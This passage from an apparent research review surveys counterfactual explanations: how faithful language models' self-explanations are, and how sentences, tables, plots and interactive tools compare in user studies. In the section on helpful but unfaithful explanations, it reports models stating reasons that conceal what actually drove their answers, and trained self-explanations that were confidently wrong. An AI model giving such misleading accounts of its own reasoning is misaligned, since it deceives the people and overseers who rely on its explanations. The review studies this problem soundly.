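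| Explanation | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

Smoother wording didn't help, but a whole sentence from the passage did. Step-by-step reasoning had a large lead here, but the January study found no advantage for it over later justifications, so the lead may depend on the type of question.

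Much of that lead probably has little to do with the particular model. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, the gain was still 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama. In one example, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. This helps GPT-5-mini predict that the model won't give a founding date for the Eastern office, but it would also help predict any careful reader's answer.

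Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most were descriptions of people, such as patients or employees, and the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. To compare models fairly, the researchers divided the gain by the most it could have been:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

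The models' explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction when five other language models acted as predictors. A rise in accuracy from 80% to 86%, for instance, closes 30% of the gap. On average, the explanations closed 43% of the gap for diabetes predictions but only 6% for moral dilemmas.

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extend the measure to answers longer than a word or two. They treat the reader's prediction as a set of expected outputs, then check whether the explanation narrows that set and whether the model's actual output falls inside it.

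### Searching from outside

Instead of asking the model, we can test changes on it, as the earlier methods do. A language model can still help by writing the changed texts. Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, had one language model edit a text until a separate, smaller classifier gave it a different label. After each failed attempt, the editor received feedback, such as the classifier's confidence or the words that had influenced it most. The editing stopped as soon as the label changed, because further edits could undo the change.

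With a 70-billion-parameter editor, a single request changed the classifier's label for 42% of news articles. Repeated attempts with combined feedback raised this to 97.5%, but the similarity in meaning between the edited and original articles fell from 0.71 to 0.46, where 1 means identical. For pairs of sentences where the editor could change only the first, the success rate reached only 59%. Checking each edit prevents false counterfactual sentences, but it doesn't ensure that the editor finds a small change.

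Other methods explain a language model's longer outputs by changing the prompt. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, start with the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". The older model GPT-2 wrote 100 stories from it, and a second program scored the sentiment of each. The scores varied widely, so one story could not show the prompt's effect. The average score was negative, but it became positive when the word "horrible" was removed. The resulting counterfactual sentence describes only the average, because GPT-2 still wrote many gloomy stories without the word.

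The search replaces each word in turn with underscores, runs the model several times and checks whether the score crosses a chosen threshold. It then tries combinations of the remaining words, starting with the smallest combinations. A combination counts as an explanation only if replacing just some of its words would not have been enough to cross the threshold.

This takes many runs. With 10 runs per candidate, a 20-word prompt needs 210 runs just to score the original and test each word alone. Testing every pair would take another 1,900. Rare outputs need more runs per candidate. Goethals and colleagues used 100 when looking for toxic text, which would raise the 210 runs to 2,100. They stopped each search after 60 seconds, which wasn't enough to find an explanation for some long prompts.

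Even so, chance can produce a false result. In the toxicity study, a word counted as an explanation if masking it left fewer than 5 toxic outputs in 100. If a prompt's true rate of toxic outputs were 6% and masking a word made no difference, the count would still fall below 5 more than a quarter of the time.

Some of the results are also hard to interpret. A headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Donald Trump to a debate led a small model called OLMo to write a right-leaning article in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "Trump" reduced this to zero, but masking "to" also reduced it to one. The word "to" seems unlikely to carry a political leaning, so the gap left by masking may have changed the output.

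The words that often made a difference across many headlines had a similar effect in new ones. Goethals and colleagues took 100 new headlines rich in the 20 words that most often made a difference, and OLMo's articles leaned right 49.8% of the time, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%.

A more flexible search uses a language model as the investigator. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that looks for odd answers in real conversations and edits the prompts to find out what caused those answers. In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma model to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). Gemma wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but it returns 2 to 11. The error appeared in 26 of 30 runs. When the investigator renamed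 the inputs to a and b, it appeared in only one, so the names "max" and "min" had caused most of the errors.

Each investigation involves 5 to 15 such experiments and costs about $1 to $2 with Claude Opus as the investigator, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model. A developer studying a fault can afford that, but it costs a lot more than asking Gemma why it made the mistake.

### Helpful without being faithful

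An explanation can misdescribe how a model reached its answer and still help people predict its answers. Suppose a language model refuses loans because of low savings but writes that the applicant's income was too low. People with low incomes usually have low savings too, so a reader who believes the explanation will predict most decisions correctly. But an applicant who gets a raise and saves none of it will be refused again, even though the explanation implied that a higher income would be enough.

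In the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car would go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, and explained that with equal numbers it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. The counterfactual sentence "If the men and women had changed places, I would have swerved" would have been true, and it would have shown that the choice depended on where the men and women were, which the stated principle concealed. Across the models tested, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

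Researchers disagree about whether a model has any special knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations closed slightly more of the gap, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict the effects of prompt edits, and each learned to predict the other as accurately as itself. The results might differ because an explanation can contain traces of a model's reasoning that a yes-or-no prediction doesn't. But even the favourable result is small, and most of the benefit seems to come from information that another capable model could supply.

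Training can improve self-explanations, but so far mainly in narrow settings. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded models for written reasoning that let another model predict their answers to altered questions. Some questions contained a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. Training made it easier to tell from the reasoning whether the hint had changed the answer, with a gain of 35 points. The gain was only 2 points on more varied questions.

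Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were often wrong.

These results support using self-explanations to generate hypotheses. A developer reviewing thousands of answers can benefit from explanations that are right more often than not, and can test the important ones by editing the prompt. But an applicant is asking about a single decision, and the explanation she gets could be false even if most are right. A lender that used a language model would therefore need to run the changed application through the model before sending her the explanation, and if the change worked, search for a smaller one that also did.

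## Comparing sentences with tables and pictures

Instead of writing a sentence, a lender that has verified a change could put the applicant's actual income of £30,000 next to the £56,000 she needed in a table, or mark both figures on a number line. Most user studies of counterfactuals have presented them only as text, so these studies can't show whether the sentence itself helped or whether any display of the same numbers would have worked as well.

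VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, compared all three displays. They also compared single points with regions, and this difference mattered far more than the display.

### The same loan explanation in three displays

The researchers trained a random forest on public loan data to approve or reject applications using four features: the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the length of the loan. They chose 12 rejected applications and used their FACET system to compute a point and a region for each. In an online survey, 252 American adults played the part of loan applicants. Each person saw one kind of display, with either points or regions, which made six groups of about 42 people.

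The displays contained the same information:

- The table listed each feature's actual value next to its new value. With points, the new income might be $854, and with regions, $412 to $1,013.
- The sentence followed a fixed template. It opened with the decision, gave each new value followed by "rather than" and the actual one, and ended with the unchanged features in brackets. Regions used the word "between".
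- The plot had a number line for each feature, with both values marked on it. A region appeared as a shaded bar.

All three used red for actual values that had to change, blue for the new values and grey for features that stayed the same. A separate panel listed the whole application, so even people who read sentences could see the actual values.

Participants then answered 12 questions, four of each kind, with the explanation still on the screen:

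- **Alteration:** Which of two changes is more likely to get this application approved, or would neither help?
- **Prediction:** Would the model accept or reject this new application, and is that "very likely" or "somewhat likely"?
- **Sensitivity:** This application has now been successful. Which feature, if it changed by a small amount, would be most likely to lead to a rejection?

The sensitivity question matters to an applicant who has reached the required figures and must maintain them while the lender processes her new application. Participants could earn up to $2 for correct answers on top of their $4 fee, which gave them a reason to read carefully.

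### What readers understood

The display had no detectable effect on the number of correct answers (p = 0.75). A high p-value alone is weak evidence that two things are equal, so VanNostrand and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor and found that the results were 22 times as probable if the display made no difference as if it did. They also found no effect of the display on satisfaction or trust.

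Regions, on the other hand, did much better than points:

| Measure | Points | Regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, out of 12 | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Readers' rating of their own understanding, out of 25 | 13.49 | 18.33 |
| Predictions marked "very likely", out of 4 | 1.31 | 2.17 |

People given point-based explanations got only about one more answer right than they would have by guessing at random. Guessing would get about a third of the alteration questions right, half of the prediction questions (if only "accept" or "reject" counted) and a quarter of the sensitivity questions, for a total of 4.3 correct answers. Points gave people so little information that a better display could hardly have helped. People given regions had much more information and still fell well short of full marks, so a better display might have helped them more, but the researchers found no clear sign that the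 display mattered more for one type of explanation than for the other.

Participants' comments help explain the gap. Of the 125 people with points, 45 wrote that they judged whether an application was "close" or "similar" to the one in the explanation. This is unreliable, because an application very near the point can fail while one much further away succeeds. Of the 127 people with regions, 59 checked whether each value fell inside its range, and 42 looked for the feature with the least room to change.

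However, the questions favored people who were shown regions. To write a sensitivity question, the researchers took an application that matched the explanation and moved one feature close to the end of its approved range. People who could see the range only had to notice which value was near a limit, while people who saw a single point had no limits to check. The result shows that readers can use the extra information in a region, but not that a region makes the same information clearer.

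The edge of a region also isn't always where the model's decision changes. The region in the earlier example covered incomes of £56,000 to £70,000 and savings of £12,000 to £20,000. If the applicant had an income of £57,000 and savings of £16,000, her income would be close to its lower limit, so a reader would name income as the sensitive feature. But her score would be 89, and losing £5,000 of income would lower it to 84, which is still enough. Losing £5,000 of savings would lower it to 79, and the lender would refuse her. If the researchers marked answers by the region's edges, as their description suggests, participants may have earned some of their sensitivity points by reading the region correctly rather than by understanding the model.

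More than a quarter of participants (69 of 252) also didn't see why the suggested values would help, especially when the suggestion was to earn less or borrow more. None of the displays could resolve this complaint. The suggestions correctly described the model's behavior, but a counterfactual doesn't explain why the model follows the rule behind it.

### Speed and confidence

People took 6.00 minutes on average to answer the 12 questions with plots, 7.02 with tables and 8.17 with sentences. Only the difference between plots and sentences, about 11 seconds per question, was statistically significant. VanNostrand and colleagues suggest that people had to scan the sentence several times to find the value they needed, whereas a number line put it in a predictable place. People who took longer didn't understand more or less than the others.

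The display also changed how much regions added to people's confidence. With sentences and tables, people shown regions were clearly more confident in their predictions than people shown points. With plots, there was no significant difference (p = 0.92), even though a dot on a number line gives a reader much less information than a bar. People were either too confident with the dots or not confident enough with the bars, and the comparison doesn't show which.

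Ratings of understanding followed a related pattern. Among people with points, those who saw plots rated their understanding differently from those who read sentences, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). Among people with regions, the two groups' ratings were nearly identical (p = 0.99). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the result for confidence.

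The finding that the display doesn't affect understanding applies to a fairly narrow case. Four features fit easily into any of the three displays, and the researchers deliberately made the displays alike in colour, order and layout. They tested only one sentence template, which was longer than necessary because it listed the features that stayed the same. A shorter sentence, such as "If your income had been £56,000, you would have been offered the loan", contains only one figure and might have been as quick to use as a plot. The participants also had no loan at stake and were trained to use their display before the questions began, whereas a real applicant reading a letter from her bank gets no such training.

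### Whether ranges help in another task

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared points with ranges again and found a much smaller advantage. They asked 236 online workers to estimate the prices of Dutch houses described by ten features. Participants received no explanation, a set of feature weights, a point-based counterfactual or a range-based one. The counterfactuals described a house whose predicted price was €50,000 lower, and each range covered a tenth of the feature's span.

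In the first part, participants saw the model's prediction and any explanation, and then estimated the true price. People shown ranges came significantly closer to it than people shown no explanation, but people shown points did not. Ranges reduced the error by 0.16 on a standardised scale and points by 0.12, and the difference between the two was not significant. The result is in the same direction as the loan experiment's, but it does not confirm that ranges are better than points.

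The second part came closer to testing whether people understood the model. Participants saw only the house, estimated its price and guessed what the model would predict, then saw the explanation as feedback. No group was significantly better at guessing the model's prediction. In the loan experiment, by contrast, people could compare each new application with the explanation in front of them. Ranges seem to help with that comparison, but there is no evidence yet that people learn more from them about how the model behaves in general.

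Even the improvement in the first part may not reflect better understanding. In the final part, people with ranges let the model make the estimate more often than people with no explanation did, provided they could see all ten features. The model was fairly accurate, so anyone who stayed closer to its predictions would have got closer to the true prices.

Röber and colleagues also randomly assigned each participant to a sentence, a table or a visual display. They used format only as a control and didn't report how the three compared. When they accounted for format, ranges still had an advantage over no explanation.

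An earlier loan experiment by Bove and colleagues (2023) suggests why ranges might help. People who saw several counterfactual points on cards understood the system better than people who saw only one. A range, like a set of points, gives the reader more than one example of an application that would succeed, so the amount of information may matter more than its form.

### Tables of examples and graphs

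*Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments that compared a table with a graph for presenting counterfactuals about a model's confidence rather than its decision. One model predicted whether a person earned less than $50,000 a year, and the other whether an employee would leave a company. Confidence was the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers, so a model that gave them 80% and 20% had a confidence of 60%.

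In one example, the model predicted with 57.8% confidence that a 63-year-old service worker earned less than $50,000. The table showed that its confidence would have been 30.1% if he had been a manager and 42.1% if he had worked in a skilled specialty. The graph showed the model's confidence across the possible values of a single feature. Participants then had to pick which of three people the model would be most confident about or say that they didn't have enough information. They gained a point for a correct answer and lost two for a wrong one.

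Each experiment had 90 participants, with 30 seeing the table, 30 the graph and 30 no explanation. Both displays improved scores compared with no explanation. The difference between them was not significant in either experiment (p = 0.13 for income and 0.86 for employees), though only fairly large differences are detectable with groups of 30. People who saw the graph trusted the model more and were more satisfied in the income experiment, but not in the employee experiment.

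A later analysis of the same experiments is more informative. Le, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*, examined participants' written reasons for their answers and found that the two displays led to different mistakes. These are the most common ones, with the two experiments added together:

| Problem | Table | Graph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed that confidence rose or fell steadily across numbered categories | 39 | 21 |
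| Read a trend backwards | 27 | 23 |
| Saw no trend | 25 | 12 |
| Picked the person with the lowest confidence instead of the highest | 13 | 15 |
| Thought the example was too different from the case in the question | 21 | 0 |
| Would not extend a trend beyond the values shown | 3 | 15 |

People with tables tended to look for the most similar example instead of working out the trend. In one question, the employees had daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247, and the model was more confident that employees with lower rates would leave. One participant chose 247 because it was closest to a rate of 400 in the table. People with graphs saw the trend more easily but were reluctant to extend it past the end of the plotted line.

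The most common mistake was assuming that a higher number meant higher confidence, which participants did because the employee data used numbers for categories such as job level. Nobody made this mistake in the income experiment, where the categories had names such as "Manager" and "Service".

This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with loans, because the table and the graph held different information. The graph covered every value of one feature, while the table gave only a couple of alternatives. Le and colleagues also didn't test a sentence, although their method can produce one. A sentence would presumably share the table's weakness, since the reader would also have to guess the trend, and from a single example.

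### Text and pictures in other explanations

In experiments with other kinds of explanation, no format was consistently best either. VanNostrand and colleagues cite work by Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021), who explained predictions of how long an article would take to read. People understood the predictions best when text and a visual display appeared together. In *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021) showed 80 people information about loan and reoffending predictions as text or as scatterplots. People considered the predictors fairer when the information was in text. This is a reason to be cautious about text, because it can make a system seem fairer without changing it.

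The reader's background may matter too. In *Evaluating graph-based explanations for AI-based recommender systems* (2024), experts understood text better than a graph, while non-experts did equally well with both. An earlier study, which the paper cites as a contrast, found that lay readers did better with text. In *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking* (2024), people found search answers equally useful on average with text and visual explanations, but preferred visual explanations when they were accurate and text when they contained errors. None of these experiments used counterfactuals, so they offer only indirect evidence about the loan sentence.

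### When the features have no names

A loan application has features that people already talk about, such as income and savings. An image consists of pixels, and even a small picture of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, has 784 of them. The sentence "If pixel 402 had been slightly brighter, the program would have read a 5" would not help a reader, even if it were true. To explain an image classifier in a sentence, someone first has to find parts of the image that have names.

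Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Counterfactual Explanations with Natural Language*, made an early attempt with photographs of birds. Their program produced sentences such as "This is not a Scarlet Tanager because it does not have black wings." It worked in four steps:

1. Choose a similar-looking bird of another species, so that the comparison isn't trivial.
2. Generate descriptions of that species and extract phrases such as "black wings".
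3. Score how well each phrase fits the original photograph, and keep the one that fits worst.
4. Turn the phrase into a negative and add it to the opening words.

Naming a missing feature can help separate two similar birds. An ordinary explanation described a blue-winged warbler as a yellow bird with a black wing and a pointy black beak, but this also fitted the common yellowthroat in the comparison picture. The counterfactual sentence described the warbler as lacking a black face, which the yellowthroat has.

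Hendricks and colleagues checked how often the supposedly missing feature appeared in people's descriptions of the same photograph. This happened 7.4% of the time with their best version and 16.3% when the program picked a phrase at random. They didn't test the sentences on readers.

The researchers called these counterfactual explanations, but the sentences don't mean that the classifier would have chosen another species if the wings had been black. The program never tested this by editing the wings and rerunning the classifier, because realistic edits to photographs were difficult at the time. The researchers said that the text wasn't meant to reflect the network's internal reasoning, so a sentence could describe the bird correctly but be wrong about what influenced the classifier. Later image-editing methods, such as DeepBC, make it possible to test such a sentence by changing the named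 feature and recording the classifier's new output.

Another solution is to keep the counterfactual sentence but point at the feature in a picture instead of naming it. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that highlights one region in each of two bird photographs. The accompanying sentence says that if the region on the left looked like the region on the right, the bird on the left would look more like a red-faced cormorant.

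*Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which these explanations were used to teach people to recognise birds. The 26 participants identified 77.8% of birds correctly after training with the paired regions, 74.3% with a highlighted region but no comparison, and 71.1% with no explanation. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance in such a small group.

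Delaney and colleagues also ran a study in which people made the counterfactuals. They gave 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a classifier had misread. The students used a simple drawing tool to change each digit so that the classifier would label it correctly. Four existing programs, one of them based on the search by Wachter and colleagues, produced counterfactuals for the same digits.

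Three of the four programs made much smaller changes than the students did. This remained true when the researchers told half the students to make the smallest changes they could. The students mostly turned the digits into clear, typical examples. The classifier gave their versions an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.62 for the versions found by searching for the smallest change.

In a smaller trial with five students and a set of doodles, the classifier had mistaken a helicopter for a mushroom. The students added rotor blades, while the programs altered a few pixels in ways that people could barely see. A picture of the smallest change would be useless as an explanation because it would look the same as the original. The students' change is easy to see and to put into words: "If the drawing had included rotor blades, the classifier would have recognised a helicopter."

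The study doesn't show that readers learn more from the larger changes. The students were asked to help the program read the image correctly, so they had good reason to draw a clear digit, and they couldn't know how small a change would have been enough. Their changes may also reflect what a helicopter looks like more than why the classifier failed. The sentence about rotor blades would therefore need the same checks against the classifier as any other.

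### Choosing a display

The loan experiment gives no reason to avoid a sentence for one or two changes to named features. A sentence also works where a plot doesn't, such as in a phone call or text message. It can describe a trade-off as well: "Every extra £1,000 in savings would have reduced the income you needed by £2,000." Separate number lines for income and savings can't show this, because the range for one doesn't move when the other changes.

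Sentences become harder to use as the number of features grows. In a sentence with ten new values and ten old ones, the reader would have to search for each figure, and people were already slower with four features. A table seems better for this many features, especially if it leaves unchanged entries blank, as the tables in the confidence experiments did. This judgement is based on the layout, since none of these experiments varied the number of features to find out when sentences become too hard to use.

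Plots suit people who have to make many comparisons quickly. A loan officer answering 100 questions like those in the experiment would save about 18 minutes by using plots instead of sentences. But plots save time only if they are simple. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference*, Wang, Borland and Gotz (2024) found that adding counterfactual charts to ordinary charts of a data set improved people's conclusions but made them slower. Plots are also useful for showing how the output changes across a feature's whole range, if the line extends to the values the reader cares about. On any display, categories need names rather than numbers, because readers treat numbers as a scale.

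For images, the reader usually needs to see the change, and a short phrase can help her find it. When the changed part has no common name, as with a patch of texture in a medical scan, the phrase can only refer to the marked region, and the reader has to look at the picture to see what changed.

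## Comparing one sentence with dialogue and interactive tools

A lender that explains a decision with a sentence, a table or a plot has already chosen which question to answer. "If your income had been £56,000, you would have been offered the loan" is of little use to an applicant who can't earn more, and it doesn't show whether the extra £5,000 she plans to save would change the decision. With an interactive tool, she could ask about her savings, rule out a change in income or try her own figures.

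In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Sokol and Flach (2020) argue for such tools. Giving everyone a single explanation requires guessing what each person knows and wants to find out. Letting readers steer the explanation greatly reduces this guesswork. Sokol and Flach stress that readers should be able to change the content of the explanation, not just zoom in on a chart. The same tool can then serve both an applicant who wants advice and an auditor looking for discrimination.

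In 2020, Sweden's public employment service introduced a program that predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months and recommends what support to give. Users couldn't ask it questions. Berman (2026), in *What do you base that conclusion on?*, describes how it listed ten factors behind each recommendation without explaining how they had contributed. One caseworker, in effect asking for a counterfactual, complained of not understanding "what tilts the scale if you get a no".

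### Glass-Box

Sokol and Flach (2018), in *Glass-Box*, presented a voice assistant that answers such requests. It explains a decision tree trained on German credit data. Users play one of ten fictional loan applicants, hear the decision and then question it by speaking or typing. The table shows the kinds of question it accepts, with answers that the invented lender could give:

| Question | What the program does | Possible answer |
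| --- | --- | --- |
| "Why?" | Finds the shortest counterfactual | "If your income had been £56,000, you would have been offered the loan." |
| "Why, despite my income?" | Leaves income unchanged | "If your savings had been £25,000, you would have been offered the loan." |
| "Why, given my income and savings?" | Changes both named features | "If your income had been £40,000 and your savings £20,000, you would have been offered the loan." |
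| "What if my income had been £50,000?" | Runs the model on the user's figure | "You would still have been refused." |

Each time the user asks "Why?" again, the program gives the next shortest counterfactual, until none are left. Users can also ask whether the decision was fair. The program then looks for a counterfactual that depends on a feature its designers have marked as protected, such as age or gender, and reports unfair treatment if it finds one.

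A decision tree makes these answers easy to compute. The program compares the applicant's path through the tree with every path to the opposite decision and looks for the one that requires the fewest changes.

The 2018 paper announced a questionnaire to compare these explanations with the tree itself. In the 2020 paper, Sokol and Flach instead report informal conversations with six experts at a conference and 11 visitors to a research festival. Many were satisfied with the answers and said the personalised explanations gave them information the default one had not. Some found the voice slow and clunky and switched to reading the answers. The most common worry was that they could not argue with the program or persuade it that their case was unusual. All 17 had chosen to try the device and nobody tested what they had learned, so the conversations are evidence that people liked asking questions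 but don't show whether doing so helped them understand the model.

Entering 13 personal details by voice was so tedious that Sokol and Flach replaced this step with printed cards for the ten applicants, and now recommend an ordinary form. Some answers became monologues because the program repeated every condition the user had set. People also tended to assume that an explanation for one applicant applied to similar ones, which can be wrong. With the invented lender, an applicant with the same income but only £8,000 in savings would need an income of £64,000, not £56,000.

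Answering many questions also reveals the model. "Had you been older than 25" shows that the tree splits at age 25, and someone who asked enough questions could reconstruct the whole tree. Sokol and Flach suggest limiting the number of questions or replacing exact figures with phrases such as "slightly older". But vague figures would not help an applicant who wants to know how much she needs to save.

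### Asking more means knowing more

The same leak makes interactive tools hard to test fairly. Suppose the loan applicant asks two questions and learns that either an income of £56,000 or savings of £25,000 would have been enough. If she guesses that the lender adds up weighted amounts, she can work out that each pound of savings counts as much as two pounds of income, which she couldn't learn from either answer alone.

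She would probably do better on a test about the lender's model than someone who had read only the income sentence. But a letter containing both sentences would have told her the same thing. Researchers have to compare people who could get the same information in different ways to find out whether asking questions itself helps.

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tried to do this with 64 students from technical or engineering courses at a German university. The students studied a model that predicted a yes-or-no outcome from five features, labelled A to E. Only A, B and C affected the outcome. The letters kept students from using general knowledge to guess the answers.

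Each student had 30 minutes to explore the same ten cases. Clicking a button produced a table of ten counterfactuals for the chosen case, and students could click as often as they liked. Sliders set how readily the program changed each feature and could exclude a feature altogether. The three groups, of 21 or 22 students each, differed in who controlled the sliders:

- In the fixed group, the sliders stayed at their neutral setting.
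- In the random group, the program chose new settings for every request.
- In the user-controlled group, the students set the sliders themselves.

Every participant received more than one counterfactual, and even the fixed group could keep generating new sets. The experiment therefore tests whether control over the search helps people who can already explore counterfactuals, not whether an interactive tool is better than a single sentence.

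Afterwards, the students named the features that affected the outcome, predicted the model's decision for new cases and chose the change most likely to reverse a decision. They also rated their understanding, their confidence, the explanations and the effort involved:

| Average score | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
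| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Self-reported understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Confidence, out of 7 | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

The groups did not differ significantly in correct answers, satisfaction or confidence. Students in the fixed group rated their understanding significantly higher than those who controlled the sliders. Students who controlled the sliders were significantly more frustrated than either of the other groups. Mental demand was also highest in the slider group, and it was significantly lower in the fixed group than in both others.

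With so few students, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The averages and their spread are compatible with user control being anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 0.6 points better than fixed settings on the ten-point test. A large benefit looks unlikely, at least for this task. However, the task was fairly easy, and the sliders might have helped more with a harder model.

The groups didn't have quite the same amount of information either. All three could request as many counterfactuals as they liked, but the fixed group requested far fewer. Calculating roughly from the group averages, its students requested about 30 sets each, compared with 70 or more per student in each of the other groups. Students could also use the sliders to exclude a feature, which produced counterfactuals the fixed group might never have seen. The fixed group therefore did just as well with less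 information, which makes the result less favourable to the sliders.

Kölmel and colleagues suggest that people with less control were more prone to overestimate their understanding. Or the students may have read the question differently. They were asked whether they understood "how the application's algorithm works", and those with sliders had more of the application to understand. The sliders may also have been confusing. One passage in the paper describes lower settings as making a feature more likely to change, except for the lowest, which excluded it. A later passage implies that the scale ran the other way. Some of the frustration could have come from this particular design.

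Naming the features with letters also removed the main reason for asking a follow-up question. A loan applicant who knows she can't earn more might want to rule out a change in income, but no one has such a reason to rule out a change in feature B.

### Studies that found gains

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, found a clear advantage for an interactive display. They asked 199 online workers to study a model that sorted applicants to a graduate school into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. Some participants could change any of an applicant's 15 features and watch the decision update. Others could only browse fixed profiles. Half the displays of each kind also showed how the features added up to the decision. A further group saw only a list of the features, answered 4.63 of 12 questions correctly and took 4.8 minutes.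 The table shows how much each display added to those figures:

| Display | Extra correct answers | Extra minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed profiles | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| Fixed profiles, with the calculation | 1.34 | 2.7 |
| Adjustable profile | 2.31 | 5.2 |
| Adjustable profile, with the calculation | 2.87 | 7.1 |

Cheng and colleagues report an advantage of about two questions for the interactive displays. They appear to have counted people who saw only the list among those with fixed profiles. In the table, the difference between adjustable and fixed profiles is 1.5 to 1.8 questions, which is still substantial.

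Added information could explain much of it. People who saw fixed profiles without the calculation were shown 20 randomly chosen applicants, who presumably differed in many ways at once. People with an adjustable profile could raise one test score, leave everything else alone and see what happened. One quiz question asked whether raising the verbal or the quantitative score would help an applicant more, which they could test directly in this way. People with adjustable profiles also spent four or five minutes longer on the task than those with fixed ones, whereas Kölmel and colleagues gave every student the same amount of time.

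A fairer comparison would record one person's trials and show them to someone else. If both did equally well, the benefit would come from seeing well-chosen examples, which a lender could print in a letter. If the person who chose the trials did better, choosing them would have helped. Cheng and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so their study shows that a tool for trying out changes can work but not why.

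The loan experiment by Bove and colleagues comes closer to separating the two. Bove (2023) describes it in a doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*. The analysis covered 109 people who read about Swann, a freelance designer whose loan application had failed. One group saw a single counterfactual on a card, another saw a grid of cards with many counterfactuals, and a third saw the grid with extra tools, including filters and labels showing how hard each change would be.

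On seven questions that all three groups could answer, people with one card got 4.16 right on average, those with the plain grid 5.14, and those whose grid had extra tools 5.0. Both grids were significantly better than the single card. The questions were about the one counterfactual that everyone had seen, so the other examples seem to have helped people interpret it. But they didn't help everyone. In their written answers, only 12 or 13 people in each group, about a third, fully grasped that the suggested changes would have reversed the decision.

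The two grids showed the same counterfactuals and differed only in their tools. On a longer test of 14 questions, people with the plain grid averaged 9.78 correct answers and people with the extra tools averaged 9.66. The tools did not improve understanding, even though the labels added some information. This agrees with the result from Kölmel and colleagues and suggests the gain came from the additional counterfactuals.

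*Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users* (Bove, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) reports that showing several counterfactuals also improved satisfaction. The thesis supports this only for the grid with the extra tools. The plain grid did not score significantly higher on satisfaction than the single card, so the tools may have made the experience more pleasant without teaching people more.

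Suffian, Kuhl and colleagues (2025), in *The role of user feedback in enhancing understanding and trust*, used a game in which players chose leaves to feed an alien. Players set limits on how many leaves of each plant to use, and the program searched for a healthy diet within those limits. When a choice failed, players in two groups could press a help button for a counterfactual suggestion. One group's suggestions came from DiCE and the other's from UFCE, a method designed around the user's limits. A control group got no suggestions. The analysis covered 70 people.

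Both groups with suggestions scored higher in the game than the control group and were better at identifying which plants mattered. UFCE players also scored higher than DiCE players. The game score is weak evidence of understanding, because a player could improve it by following the suggestions. The questions about the plants came after the game, so the answers are better evidence that players had learned something.

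This study can't show that counterfactuals work better with user feedback than without it, although Kölmel and colleagues cite it for that claim. Suffian and colleagues took input from players in both groups that received counterfactuals, so the difference between UFCE and DiCE must come from something else, such as the suggestions each method produced. The control group received no suggestions, so comparing it with the other two groups shows the value of having some explanation. The UFCE and DiCE groups also gave similar answers to most of the questions about satisfaction, and trust in the system did not differ among the three groups.

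### What people do in conversation

In these experiments, people clicked buttons, moved sliders or chose from menus. A conversation lets a reader ask a question in her own words, but a program then has to infer what she means and what she already assumes.

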